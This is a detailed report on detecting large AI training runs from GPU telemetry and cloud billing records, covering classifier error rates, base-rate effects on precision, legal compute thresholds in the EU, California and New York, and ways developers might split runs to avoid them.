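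Take a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs that uses two-byte numbers, and suppose that a language model reads a prompt of L tokens. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2 × 4,096² operations. The chip has to load the weights once (2 × 4,096² bytes), load the inputs (2 × 4,096 × L bytes) and store the outputs (the same again). The arithmetic intensity is therefore:

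I = (2 × L × 4,096²) / (2 × 4,096² + 4 × 4,096 × L) = L / (1 + L/2,048)

When the model generates text for one user, it processes one token at a time, so the arithmetic intensity is about 1 and the chip mostly waits for data from memory. When it reads a prompt of 4,096 tokens, the intensity is 4,096/3, or about 1,365. In this layer, arithmetic replaces memory as the limit on speed at about 230 tokens. For whole models, *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) puts that threshold at roughly 1,000 tokens.

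Suppose the same layer is training on a batch of eight texts with 512 tokens each, which is also 4,096 tokens. The forward pass has the same intensity as reading the prompt. Each of the two multiplications in the backward pass uses matrices of the same sizes, so its intensity is also 1,365. Together, the two passes do three times as many operations as reading the prompt and move three times as many bytes, so the overall intensity is the same. Only the weight update has a different intensity, which is below 1 because Adam moves more than 20 bytes per weight for about a dozen operations.

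Generation can also approach the training range. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a server handling many users at once can use each weight for several tokens after loading it. With 256 users, the formula gives about 228 operations per byte for this layer. The figure for a whole server would be lower, because the chip must also load stored data from each user's conversation.

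Rahman and Tajdari ran neural networks on an H100 NVL without updating their weights, and measured 286 combinations of model and settings. Of these, 115 involved language models processing prompts, 95 image classification and 30 text generation. In 101 of the 286 (35%), the arithmetic intensity was within the range they had measured for training. They chose the 286 as borderline cases, so the 35% doesn't show how common such jobs are in a data centre.

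They conclude that arithmetic intensity alone can't identify training and that a detector needs patterns over time. This conclusion follows from the overlap, but they don't report how their own classifier labelled the 101 cases. A classifier with a 3% false-alarm rate on the main collection might do much worse on those cases.

### Tests against closer imitations

Gargiulo and Kulp used inference examples that were harder to distinguish from training in their experiment with a probe on the GPU's power cables. The inference runs processed text without generating any, in batches the same size as those used for training. The training runs therefore differed only in adding a backward pass and a weight update.

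The classifier's 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models comes from these recordings, where always answering "training" would have scored 55%. Its F-score, averaged over training, inference and non-AI work, was 0.955. Kimpson repeated the design with 300 new recordings and got an average F-score of 0.933 on held-out groups of recordings.

This is good evidence that training differs measurably from the workload most like it, at least with fast measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when they cut the rate from almost ten million readings a second to 38,000. The phases of training differed most at frequencies below 200 cycles a second. Those frequencies are low for their probe but still far too high for counters read once a second, so the result doesn't show that NVIDIA's counters could make the same distinction.

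The non-AI examples were less realistic. They consisted of an idle GPU and 24 simple operations, such as sorting, Fourier transforms and copying memory, each repeated in a loop. A real simulation switches between many operations and may have a cycle more like that of training.

Kimpson and colleagues show how much the choice of non-training jobs can matter. Their main detector, using simulated power readings for a whole data centre, found at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. They then built three classifiers for single jobs, and each separated simulated training from simulated inference perfectly. But when they tried these classifiers on five other non-training loads, all three mislabelled at least 97% of each load's recordings as training. The loads included an inference server that received requests in regular bursts and a non-AI program with a training-like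 cycle.

The result shows that a 1% false-alarm rate may apply only to the kind of inference in the test. It doesn't show how often real jobs would cause false alarms, because the team created these loads from formulas, in some cases by slightly changing the formula for training. The team also designed the simulated inference to have no regular rhythm, but Wang and colleagues measured a regular rhythm on real servers. Their steadiest rhythm came from artificial requests of similar length, and ordinary customers would probably produce a less regular pattern. Recordings from commercial inference servers could show how much of a problem this is.

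### What the collections leave out

Rahman and Tajdari used only one machine at a time, with at most eight GPUs. The largest training runs use thousands of machines connected by a network, and the effect of that network on telemetry remains untested. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to be distinctive because they need so much communication. The simulations by Kimpson and colleagues support this, since power changes that happen in step across many chips add up. On a single GPU, the training cycle changed the power draw by only about 0.4%.

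The collection also had at most 19 programs outside machine learning, and one of its main non-AI categories was an idle GPU. Rahman and Tajdari list inference for many users at once, data processing and predictive analytics among the kinds of work it lacks. All of these are common in commercial data centres. The runs average less than three minutes, so the data contain little of what happens over hours, such as daily changes in demand or a program moving from one stage to another.

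*LLM-PowerTrace* could fill some of these gaps, with 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. But Wang and colleagues used different software to record the two kinds of work, and the main fine-tuning runs all used four GPUs, while inference ran on one, two or four. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising the recording software or the number of GPUs rather than training itself.

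### Letting the detector answer "cannot tell"

A detector with only two labels, "training" and "not training", has to assign one even when its score is 0.51. A three-way detector can also return "cannot tell". The simplest version uses two thresholds, such as 0.2 and 0.8. It labels a job "training" if the score is above 0.8, "not training" if it is below 0.2, and "cannot tell" if it is in between. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier also has three labels, but they are training, inference and non-AI work, so it has to assign one of these to every recording, even when the result is uncertain.

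The two-way detector in the earlier example of 100 jobs missed two training jobs and raised four false alarms. A three-way version might answer "cannot tell" for ten jobs, including both missed training jobs and three of the false alarms. It would then make only one error in the 90 jobs it labels, but somebody would have to investigate the other ten. Its error rate means little without the share of "cannot tell" answers, counted separately for training and non-training jobs. Otherwise, a detector could appear accurate by answering "cannot tell" for every server that reads long prompts.

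Two thresholds help only with jobs that score in the middle. Rahman and Tajdari describe their classifier's scores as calibrated probabilities, so about 70% of windows that score 0.7 should be training. But an unfamiliar simulation could still score 0.95, so a three-way detector also needs a novelty check that returns "cannot tell" when a job is too unlike all the examples.

The threshold for such a check is easy to get wrong. Kimpson also tried the novelty detector fitted only to text generation, with a threshold based partly on recordings of an idle GPU. The idle recordings looked so unusual that they pushed the threshold above the scores for training. The detector then flagged only 0.17% of the windows of ordinary training, and its output on permitted work did not reveal the problem. Kimpson suggests regularly running a known training job to check that the detector flags it.

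A "cannot tell" result is useful only if it leads to further checks. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think classifying work from measures such as power is likely to be difficult when states try to evade detection. They consider it more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples. They also suggest rerunning part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. These checks are expensive, so they would be practical only if "cannot tell" results were fairly rare. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp tested how often their detectors would need to return this result.

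### Reinforcement learning mixes training with inference

In reinforcement learning, a language model learns from its own output. In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), the model generates several responses to each prompt, and a training step updates the weights based on how the responses' scores compare. *Jet-RL* (2026) divides the work into generating text, reading text and training, of which only training involves a backward pass.

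*History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generation took more than 95% of the time when the maximum response length was 32,000 tokens or more. Suppose that one cycle lasts ten minutes and generation takes 95% of it. The ten minutes contain 20 windows of 30 seconds, and the training step falls in only one or two of them. A detector that classified every window correctly would label 18 or 19 of them "inference". "Cannot tell" would be the wrong answer here, because the job contains both kinds of work and the detector could classify every window with certainty.

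Steady, heavy GPU use is also a less reliable sign of training when the program uses reinforcement learning. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tracked GPU activity while an AI agent worked on six tasks. The early stages of training a model kept all four GPUs busy most consistently, while reinforcement learning used them in short bursts separated by pauses or partial activity. Each task was run only once, but the pattern fits the way reinforcement learning alternates between generating outputs and updating the model.

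Many developers use separate GPUs for generating text and for updating the model. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a system in which some GPUs keep generating while others update the model, and the generating GPUs receive the new weights after each training step. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives power figures for this arrangement from the development of Olmo 3, a family of language models. The generating GPUs drew an estimated 600 watts each and did essentially the same work as an ordinary inference service. The training GPUs drew only 130 to 220 watts because they spent about three quarters of the time waiting for new text. A detector that associated training with high power would therefore flag the generating GPUs instead of the training GPUs.

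*CTRL* (2026) describes a system that runs generation and training on the same GPU at the same time, so the GPU's telemetry combines the two patterns. A detector trained only on separate examples of each might not recognise the mixture.

If training means that a job updates a model's weights, then all of these jobs are training, including the parts that only generate text. A detector that classifies jobs therefore has to combine results from all of a job's GPUs, over a period long enough to include an update. A cluster's scheduler records which GPUs belong to a job, but a sensor attached to one GPU doesn't show this. The regular delivery of new weights might help link the GPUs that generate text to the GPUs that update the weights, but none of the detection experiments tested this.

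Even with complete records, the label can depend on how a developer organises the work. Morrison and colleagues report that Olmo 3's developers used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a separate supercomputer to generate synthetic data for training. This work updated no weights, so a detector should label it as inference. If the same GPUs had generated the same text as part of a reinforcement-learning job, the detector should have labelled that job as training.

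## When does a training job count as large?

A training detector gives the same result for an image-recognition model that a student trains overnight on one GPU and a language model trained for three months on 30,000 GPUs, because both jobs update weights. Laws on advanced AI cover only the language model, so a regulator also needs to estimate how much computation a run has used. That estimate depends mainly on the number of chips and how long they ran, and it doesn't require a classifier.

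### Chips, time and speed

The laws measure training in operations, each of which is typically one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The European Commission (2025) gives a formula for the total in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak rate in operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak that the chips achieve. The Commission uses a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s (trillion floating-point operations per second) for NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million GPU-hours, or about 98 days on 30,000 GPUs. If the student's job lasted ten hours on one H100, it used about one seven-millionth as many operations.

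The answer depends heavily on utilisation and on how many bits the chip uses to store each number (the number format). NVIDIA rates the H100 about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

| Number format | Peak rate (teraFLOP/s) | Utilisation | GPU-hours for 10^26 operations | Days on 30,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | 30% | 94 million | 130 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 40% | 70 million | 98 |
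| 16-bit | 989 | 50% | 56 million | 78 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 30% | 47 million | 65 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 40% | 35 million | 49 |

The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the number format. A developer who switches to 8-bit numbers could therefore reach a threshold in half the time. The speedup is usually smaller, because some steps still need longer numbers or wait for memory.

The U in the formula is easy to confuse with the "GPU utilisation" in NVIDIA's telemetry, which measures only how often the chip was busy. A GPU can show 100% on that counter while running at 40% of its peak rate, and using 100% in the formula would then overestimate the computation by a factor of 2.5.

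Published estimates also disagree. *Governing Through the Cloud* equates 10^26 operations with about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At 989 teraFLOP/s per chip, that many H100s would perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so about 38,000 would be enough to reach 10^26.

Counting floating-point operations directly would avoid these guesses. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for this, but they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. A regulator therefore couldn't rely on them if the chip's owner wanted to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

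The developer can also estimate the total from the model's size and the amount of training data. For many large language models, C ≈ 6PD, where C is the total number of operations, P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, and the backward pass takes about four. By this formula, a model with 500 billion weights reaches 10^26 operations after about 33 trillion tokens. A cloud provider can't see P or D, but it could compare the developer's declared figures with the GPU-hours on the bill. A large gap could mean poor utilisation or undeclared work.

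The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold.

### The legal thresholds in December 2026

The EU and two US states have set thresholds by law. A US executive order, since revoked, used the same figure as the states.

| Rule | Threshold | Main reporting duties | Status |
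|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | The model's provider notifies the Commission | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Developers publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Much the same as California's, and large developers also file a disclosure statement | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
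| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Developers reported large training runs, and cloud providers were to report those of foreign customers | Revoked in January 2025 |

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 operations. The model is then classified as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. This threshold is unchanged in the July 2026 consolidated text, given in the European Commission's *Article 51*. According to the Commission's summary in *Article 52*, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider can also argue that the model shouldn't be classified this way. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the Act's explanation that developers must allocate computing power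 before training, so they can often tell before a run ends that it will pass the threshold.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The threshold may now be too low. A run on the 30,000 GPUs in the example would pass it in less than ten days. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it.

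California's threshold is ten times higher. It counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, according to the definition quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The state calls anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, a "frontier developer". The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives these developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also, among other duties, publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

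New York uses the same definition and the same revenue limit. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and negotiated the amended version with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

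Neither state explicitly requires developers to report how many operations they used. California's public report covers items such as the release date, languages and intended uses. New York's disclosure statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, though the state office that receives it can ask for more. A developer who wrongly concluded that a model was below the threshold might therefore never file anything that revealed the mistake.

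Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. California may address this. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, and must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

The revoked US order also required companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. About 101,000 H100s have a combined peak rate of 10^20 operations per second. The 30,000-GPU cluster in the example would have been exempt from this requirement, even though it could complete a reportable training run in 98 days.

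### Legal totals include some inference

The total that the EU counts can differ from the sum of the GPU-hours that a training detector flags. The Commission includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Even a perfect detector would label this work as inference and leave it out. For example, the Commission would count the 4.9 million GPU-hours of text generation for Olmo 3 unless the developers had published the data.

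The Commission also lets developers leave out some work that does update weights. They needn't count failed experiments in generating synthetic data, or the training of reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. If they train a small model to imitate a larger one, they needn't count the larger model's training towards the small model's total.

Developers can also leave some operations within the main run out of their count. To save memory, they often discard activations during the forward pass and compute them again when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass adds about a third to the operations the chips perform. The Commission doesn't require developers to count this repeated work, although a meter on the chip would include it.

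### One training run can be many jobs

A scheduler keeps records by job, but the laws apply to a model. Hardware failures and time limits can interrupt a long run, which then resumes from a saved copy of the weights, often as a new job. If the 98-day run restarted every day, the scheduler would list 98 jobs of about 10^24 operations each. Each job would use about a tenth of the EU threshold, though the full run would reach ten times it.

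Later stages may also run on other machines. In this invented example, a developer trains one model on H100s at several sites, using 16-bit numbers:

| Work | GPU-hours | Utilisation | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training, first site | 3 million | 40% | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| Main training, second site | 3 million | 40% | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 2 million | 20% | 1.4 × 10^24 |
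| Reinforcement learning | 1 million | 20% | 0.7 × 10^24 |
| Total | 9 million | | 1.07 × 10^25 |

No single row reaches 10^25 operations, but the total does. If the synthetic data were left out of the count, the total would be about 9.3 × 10^24, and the model would appear to fall below the threshold.

Somebody therefore has to link the records before comparing their total with a threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests using traffic between machines, which can show that they are working on the same task even if nobody knows what the task is. Traffic can't link a job that ended on Monday to one that started on Tuesday. To link those, a provider might check whether the same customer restarted on a similar number of chips, or whether the new job loaded files that the old one saved.

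A provider could also greatly overestimate the size of a training run by treating a large job as one run when it trains hundreds of small models to compare their settings. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes letting customers show that they divided their computing power this way.

Linking records is hardest when the work is spread over several companies. Suppose a developer runs a quarter of the 98-day job on each of four cloud providers in turn. Each provider would record 2.5 × 10^25 operations, well below the American threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* compares this to splitting a bank transfer into smaller amounts to avoid a reporting rule. It recommends monitoring the rate of computation as well as the total, because each provider would still see one customer using 30,000 GPUs at once. Ansari describes a related proposal in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and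 set warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold. Such warnings still depend on each company's own records, which don't include chips that developers own.

A developer can also split a training run across several small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. One such group of H100s would need about 585 days to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation. Six groups would need the same 98 days as a single 30,000-GPU cluster, if slower connections between the sites didn't reduce utilisation. An inspector who ruled out every site too small to finish the run alone would miss all six.

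### What a provider can learn from its bills

Cloud providers already know which chips a customer rented, how many, and for how long, because they use this information for billing. They also know how the machines are connected and can measure the data entering and leaving the cluster. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes billing data as very difficult or impossible for customers to falsify.

These records can rule out a large run without a classifier. Even if an H100 ran constantly at its full 8-bit speed, 10^26 operations would take about 14 million GPU-hours. A customer who rented 1,000 H100s for a year used at most 8.8 million GPU-hours, so those chips can't have performed 10^26 operations, whatever program they ran. The same customer could still have exceeded the EU's lower threshold, since 8.8 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision come to about 1.2 × 10^25 operations.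 Clearing the customer under the American laws also requires knowing that the model received no substantial training elsewhere.

Bills are much less useful for proving that a large training run took place. Renting 30,000 H100s for 98 days is enough for a run of 10^26 operations, but a popular chatbot could occupy the same chips for just as long. Generating text often leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, so the chatbot may perform far fewer operations for the same bill.

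The network provides some further evidence. Training one model on tens of thousands of chips normally requires fast connections between them, while a chatbot service can divide its users among many smaller groups of machines. But a provider may put a chatbot on a fully connected cluster because the cluster is available. Large simulations, such as those of climate or molecules, often need fast connections too, so they can resemble training in the rental records. Ansari notes that measuring power consumption wouldn't be enough to tell the two apart either.

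Providers could ask customers with enough chips for a large run to declare what they are doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends verifying the customer's identity, comparing the declaration with automated classification of the work, and investigating further when the result is uncertain. Checking size first would leave far fewer customers to examine, which also affects how many of the detector's alerts are correct. But a customer who declared a chatbot service and secretly trained a model could have the same bill as an honest customer, so the provider would still need telemetry or access to the work to tell them apart.

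## Which error rates matter for compute governance?

Anyone who acts on a detector's alerts needs to know what share of them will be correct. That share depends on the detector's error rates and on how rare large training runs are among the jobs it examines. A detector that does very well in a laboratory test where half the recordings are of training runs can produce almost nothing but false alarms in a data centre where large training runs are rare.

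### From error rates to precision

Let p be the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. Out of N jobs, Np are training, and the detector flags Npr of them. The other N(1 − p) jobs are not training, and it flags N(1 − p)f of those. Precision is the first group of alerts divided by all the alerts:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of an alert given training into the chance of training given an alert.

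Rahman and Tajdari report a recall of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06% on 30-second windows. Suppose for now that these rates also hold for whole jobs, and that a cloud provider runs 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are large training runs and the rest involve no training. The detector would flag about 99 of the training runs and 3,057 of the other jobs. Its precision would therefore be 99 out of 3,156, or about 3%.

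Rahman and Tajdari's precision is 97.39% at the same recall and false-alarm rate. The difference comes entirely from prevalence. Their figures imply that training made up about 54% of the test windows.

An alert multiplies the odds that a job is training by r/f, which is about 32 here. If training and other jobs are equally common, the odds rise from 1:1 to 32:1, a probability of 97%. If only one job in 1,000 is training, they rise from 1:999 to 32:999, a probability of 3%.

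For half the alerts to be correct, the detector could flag no more than about 99 of the 99,900 other jobs, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. For 90% to be correct, the rate would have to be about 0.01%. Better recall would hardly help, because a detector that missed nothing would add only one more correct alert.

The example assumes that no other job is training, which favors the detector. If 10,000 of the other jobs were small training jobs, such as students' fine-tuning runs, the detector would flag about 9,890 of them, and precision for large runs would fall below 1%. A better training detector wouldn't solve this, because it would still correctly flag these jobs as training.

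### Checking size first

The detector does not need to run on all 100,000 jobs. Billing records can rule out most of them as too small, provided that somebody has linked the jobs that belong to the same run. If 200 jobs remain and half are large training runs, the detector flags 99 of those and three of the others, for a precision of 97%.

This result holds even with a much worse detector. If the false-alarm rate were ten times higher, the detector would raise about 31 false alarms among the 200 jobs, and precision would still be 76%.

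Precision is more sensitive to the assumption that half of the remaining jobs are training. If large chatbot services outnumbered training runs, so that only 10 of 1,000 remaining jobs were training, precision would be 25% at the original error rates.

A size filter may also change the error rates. It removes idle machines, short renders and small experiments, many of which are easy to tell from training, and leaves the inference services and simulations that run on thousands of chips. Nobody has measured how often a detector mistakes those for training, so the 3.06% figure may not apply to them.

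### What accuracy and ROC curves hide

In the example of 100,000 jobs, the detector classifies 96.9% correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly. When training is this rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on how a detector classifies non-training jobs.

An ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the decision threshold changes. The area under it, AUROC, is the recall averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. A provider that can tolerate a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1% will use only a thousandth of that range, which contributes at most 0.1 percentage points to AUROC.

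The detector with the higher AUROC can therefore be the worse choice. Suppose one detector scores 1% of innocent jobs above every training job and the other 99% below. Its AUROC is 99%, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it catches no training jobs. Another detector scores 90% of training jobs above every innocent job and scatters the other 10% randomly among them. Its AUROC is only 95%, but at the same false-alarm rate it catches 90% of training jobs. In the example of 100,000 jobs, nearly half its alerts would be correct.

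A more useful summary for governance gives recall at a false-alarm rate fixed in advance, such as 0.1%, and the resulting precision at a stated prevalence.

### Base rates in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced the same problem with software that searches activity logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small office network that produces a million log records a day and has two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of which are attempted intrusions.

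| Share of intrusions detected | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Missing three intrusions in ten lowers precision by only eight percentage points. But raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 makes the alarm nearly useless, even though that rate would look excellent in most machine-learning papers.

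Axelsson also asked how many false alarms people will tolerate. No experiments had tested this for intrusion detection, but studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. A compliance officer with a week to examine each alert may be more patient than someone watching a control panel. Even so, the 0.1% false-alarm rate that gives 50% precision looks like a minimum standard.

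Axelsson compared published test results with this requirement and found that several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. In the office network, between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been real. A few others came close to the required level, though it was unclear whether they would do as well outside the tests.

Axelsson advised judging false alarms against the expected number of intrusions rather than the number of harmless events. For the GPU jobs, this gives about 31 false alarms for every large training run, which is much more informative than a false-alarm rate of 3.06%.

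### Website fingerprinting

Research on the Tor network offers a closer precedent. Tor hides which websites people visit by passing their encrypted traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. An eavesdropper near the user can't read the traffic but can record the timing and direction of its packets and compare the pattern with recordings of known pages. Like a GPU classifier, this "website fingerprinting" infers an activity from measurements that don't reveal its content.

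Early studies of website fingerprinting tested classifiers only on pages they had trained on, a setting that the Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks* calls a closed world. Some classifiers identified the right page out of 100 more than 90% of the time. In an open world, people can also visit any other page, and the eavesdropper has to pick out the few pages of interest.

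*A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (Juarez, Afroz and colleagues, 2014) tested a classifier for picking out four popular homepages from about 35,000 others. The classifier had over 90% accuracy, 80% recall and a 2.6% false-alarm rate, close to Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06%. If people visited 30,000 pages equally often, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

People visit some pages more often than others, so Juarez and colleagues also estimated prevalence from the browsing records of paid volunteers. The four homepages made up about 3.5% of visits, which raised the same classifier's precision to 53%. For four less popular pages, with 0.5% of visits, the same error rates give a precision of about 13%. (The paper prints 0.13%, which doesn't fit its other figures.)

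Rejecting uncertain answers removed more than 63% of the false alarms. Even if this step had rejected no correct answers, precision among 30,000 equally popular pages would have risen to only about 1%.

Wang (2020), in *High Precision Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, built prevalence into the measure itself:

π_r = TPR / (TPR + WPR + r × FPR)

Here r, which stood for recall earlier, is the number of visits to other pages for each visit to a monitored page. TPR is the share of monitored visits that the classifier names correctly, WPR is the share it names as a different monitored page, and FPR is the false-alarm rate. Only FPR is multiplied by r, so confusing two monitored pages does much less damage than mistaking an ordinary page for a monitored one. Similarly, it does no harm if a training detector mistakes one large language model for another.

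The best existing classifier had a recall of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Its precision was 99.5% when there was one other visit for each monitored visit, but 14.3% when there were 1,000. The ratio is almost the same for the 100 training runs among 100,000 jobs, where there are 999 other jobs for each training run.

Wang then made several classifiers more cautious, accepting lower recall as long as it stayed above 20%. The best one raised no false alarms in 80,000 visits to other pages. The true rate could still be above zero, so Wang calculated a cautious upper limit for it and reported a precision of at least 86% at 1,000 to one. Low false-alarm rates are therefore achievable in this kind of problem, but achieving them can greatly reduce recall.

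Performance fell further under real conditions. In *Online Website Fingerprinting*, Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022) trained and tested a classifier on genuine Tor traffic. It was more than 95% accurate when it monitored five popular sites, but less than 80% accurate with 25 sites and less than 60% with 100.

Newer results are better. In *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) also used real traffic as the background, but let the eavesdropper train on labelled recordings of the exact pages. Their best classifier had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 92.2% with ten other visits per monitored visit. Those figures are consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, precision would be about 18% with 1,000 other visits per monitored visit, and Shadbeh and colleagues report a rapid decline at that ratio.

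The classifiers were trained on recordings from Australia and tested on recordings from Canada. Two newer methods that had roughly matched or beaten the winner on laboratory data found almost none of the monitored pages in this test, apparently because they relied on timing that differs between networks. A training detector could fail similarly if it relied on patterns specific to one chip or data centre, although Rahman and Tajdari's detector did well on GPU models it hadn't learned from.

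An eavesdropper can use independent evidence to rule out candidates, much as a cloud provider can use a size filter. In the simulations in *Website Fingerprinting with Website Oracles* (2020), the eavesdropper could check whether any Tor user had visited a given site at the time of the recording, which greatly reduced false alarms for most websites. Both methods remove candidates before anyone has to trust the classifier, and they work best when their errors are independent of the classifier's.

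### From windows to a verdict on a job

A provider has to decide about jobs, while Rahman and Tajdari's error rates apply to 30-second windows. One hour contains 120 such windows end to end. Suppose that each window of an innocent job has a 3.06% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others. If a single alarm is enough to flag the job, the chance of flagging it within the hour is:

1 − (1 − 0.0306)^120 ≈ 98%

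On these assumptions, a majority vote over an hour gives the opposite result. To falsely flag a job that isn't training, the detector would have to be wrong on at least 61 of the 120 windows, when the average is fewer than four, and the chance of this is less than one in 10^50. It would still flag almost every training job, since it misses only 1.1% of training windows.

Errors cluster by program, so it is wrong to assume that they are independent across windows. A server that processes long prompts all day produces similar telemetry in every window, so if one window looks like training, the next probably will too.

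Rahman and Tajdari's results give some evidence that most errors come from jobs that consistently resemble another kind of job. Their classifier was 98.15% accurate on five-second windows and 98.21% accurate on 30-second windows, and accuracy was no higher than 99.0% even with windows of up to two minutes. If errors in successive five-second windows were independent, a vote among six windows would cut the error rate from 1.85% to below 0.01%. The comparison isn't exact, because the longer windows don't work by voting.

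The table shows what an hour of observation would do in three cases that all have the same 3.06% false-alarm rate per window.

| How false alarms are spread over innocent jobs | Jobs flagged if one alarm is enough | Jobs flagged by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Independently over all windows | 98% | Almost none |
| 2% of jobs set off an alarm in every window, and the rest in about 1.1% of windows | 73% | 2% |
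| 3.06% of jobs set off an alarm in every window, and the rest never do | 3.06% | 3.06% |

In the middle case, a majority vote among the 100,000 jobs would still produce about 2,000 false alarms, for a precision of 5%.

Clustering of errors matters more if a few programs account for most of the work. In *Catch Me If You Can*, a study that identified supercomputer programs from their power use, Copos and Peisert (2020) note that 10 to 50 applications make up 60–80% of the workload at many centres. A detector that misreads one of these applications will repeat the error in hundreds or thousands of jobs. But an operator who investigates one such alert may be able to explain the rest from that program. A false-alarm rate for each program would therefore be much more useful to the operator than the average.

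Misses can also cluster. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the average detection rate for types of disguised training missing from the classifier's examples ranged from 43% to 100%. Voting across windows won't detect a training run if most of its windows look like inference.

Reinforcement learning makes voting even harder. If 95% of each ten-minute cycle is text generation, an hour may contain only six windows with any training, so a majority vote, which requires 61 alarms, would miss the job. Requiring only six alarms would catch it but would also flag about 16% of non-training jobs, even if their false alarms were independent.

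A long training run gives the detector many chances. A 98-day run contains more than 280,000 windows on each GPU, so a provider could choose a very strict threshold that catches only a fifth of training windows and still collect tens of thousands of alarms. Wang tested a similar idea by trying to identify people who sometimes visited monitored pages, using 1,000 page visits per person. With a cautious classifier, the method identified 99% of people who made 1% of their visits to monitored pages, and wrongly flagged nobody. With the ordinary version of that classifier, it wrongly flagged 25% of people who never visited monitored pages.

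Nobody has tried this with training runs. It would work only if almost no programs that weren't training models set off persistent alarms at a strict threshold, and if the fifth of training windows above that threshold came from most training programs rather than a few.

### What each kind of error costs

The best threshold depends on what happens after an alert. Let M be the cost of a missed training run and A the cost of a false alarm. Flagging a job is worthwhile if the probability that it is training exceeds:

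A / (A + M)

If missing a large training run is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, for example, a regulator should flag any job with more than a 1% chance of being one.

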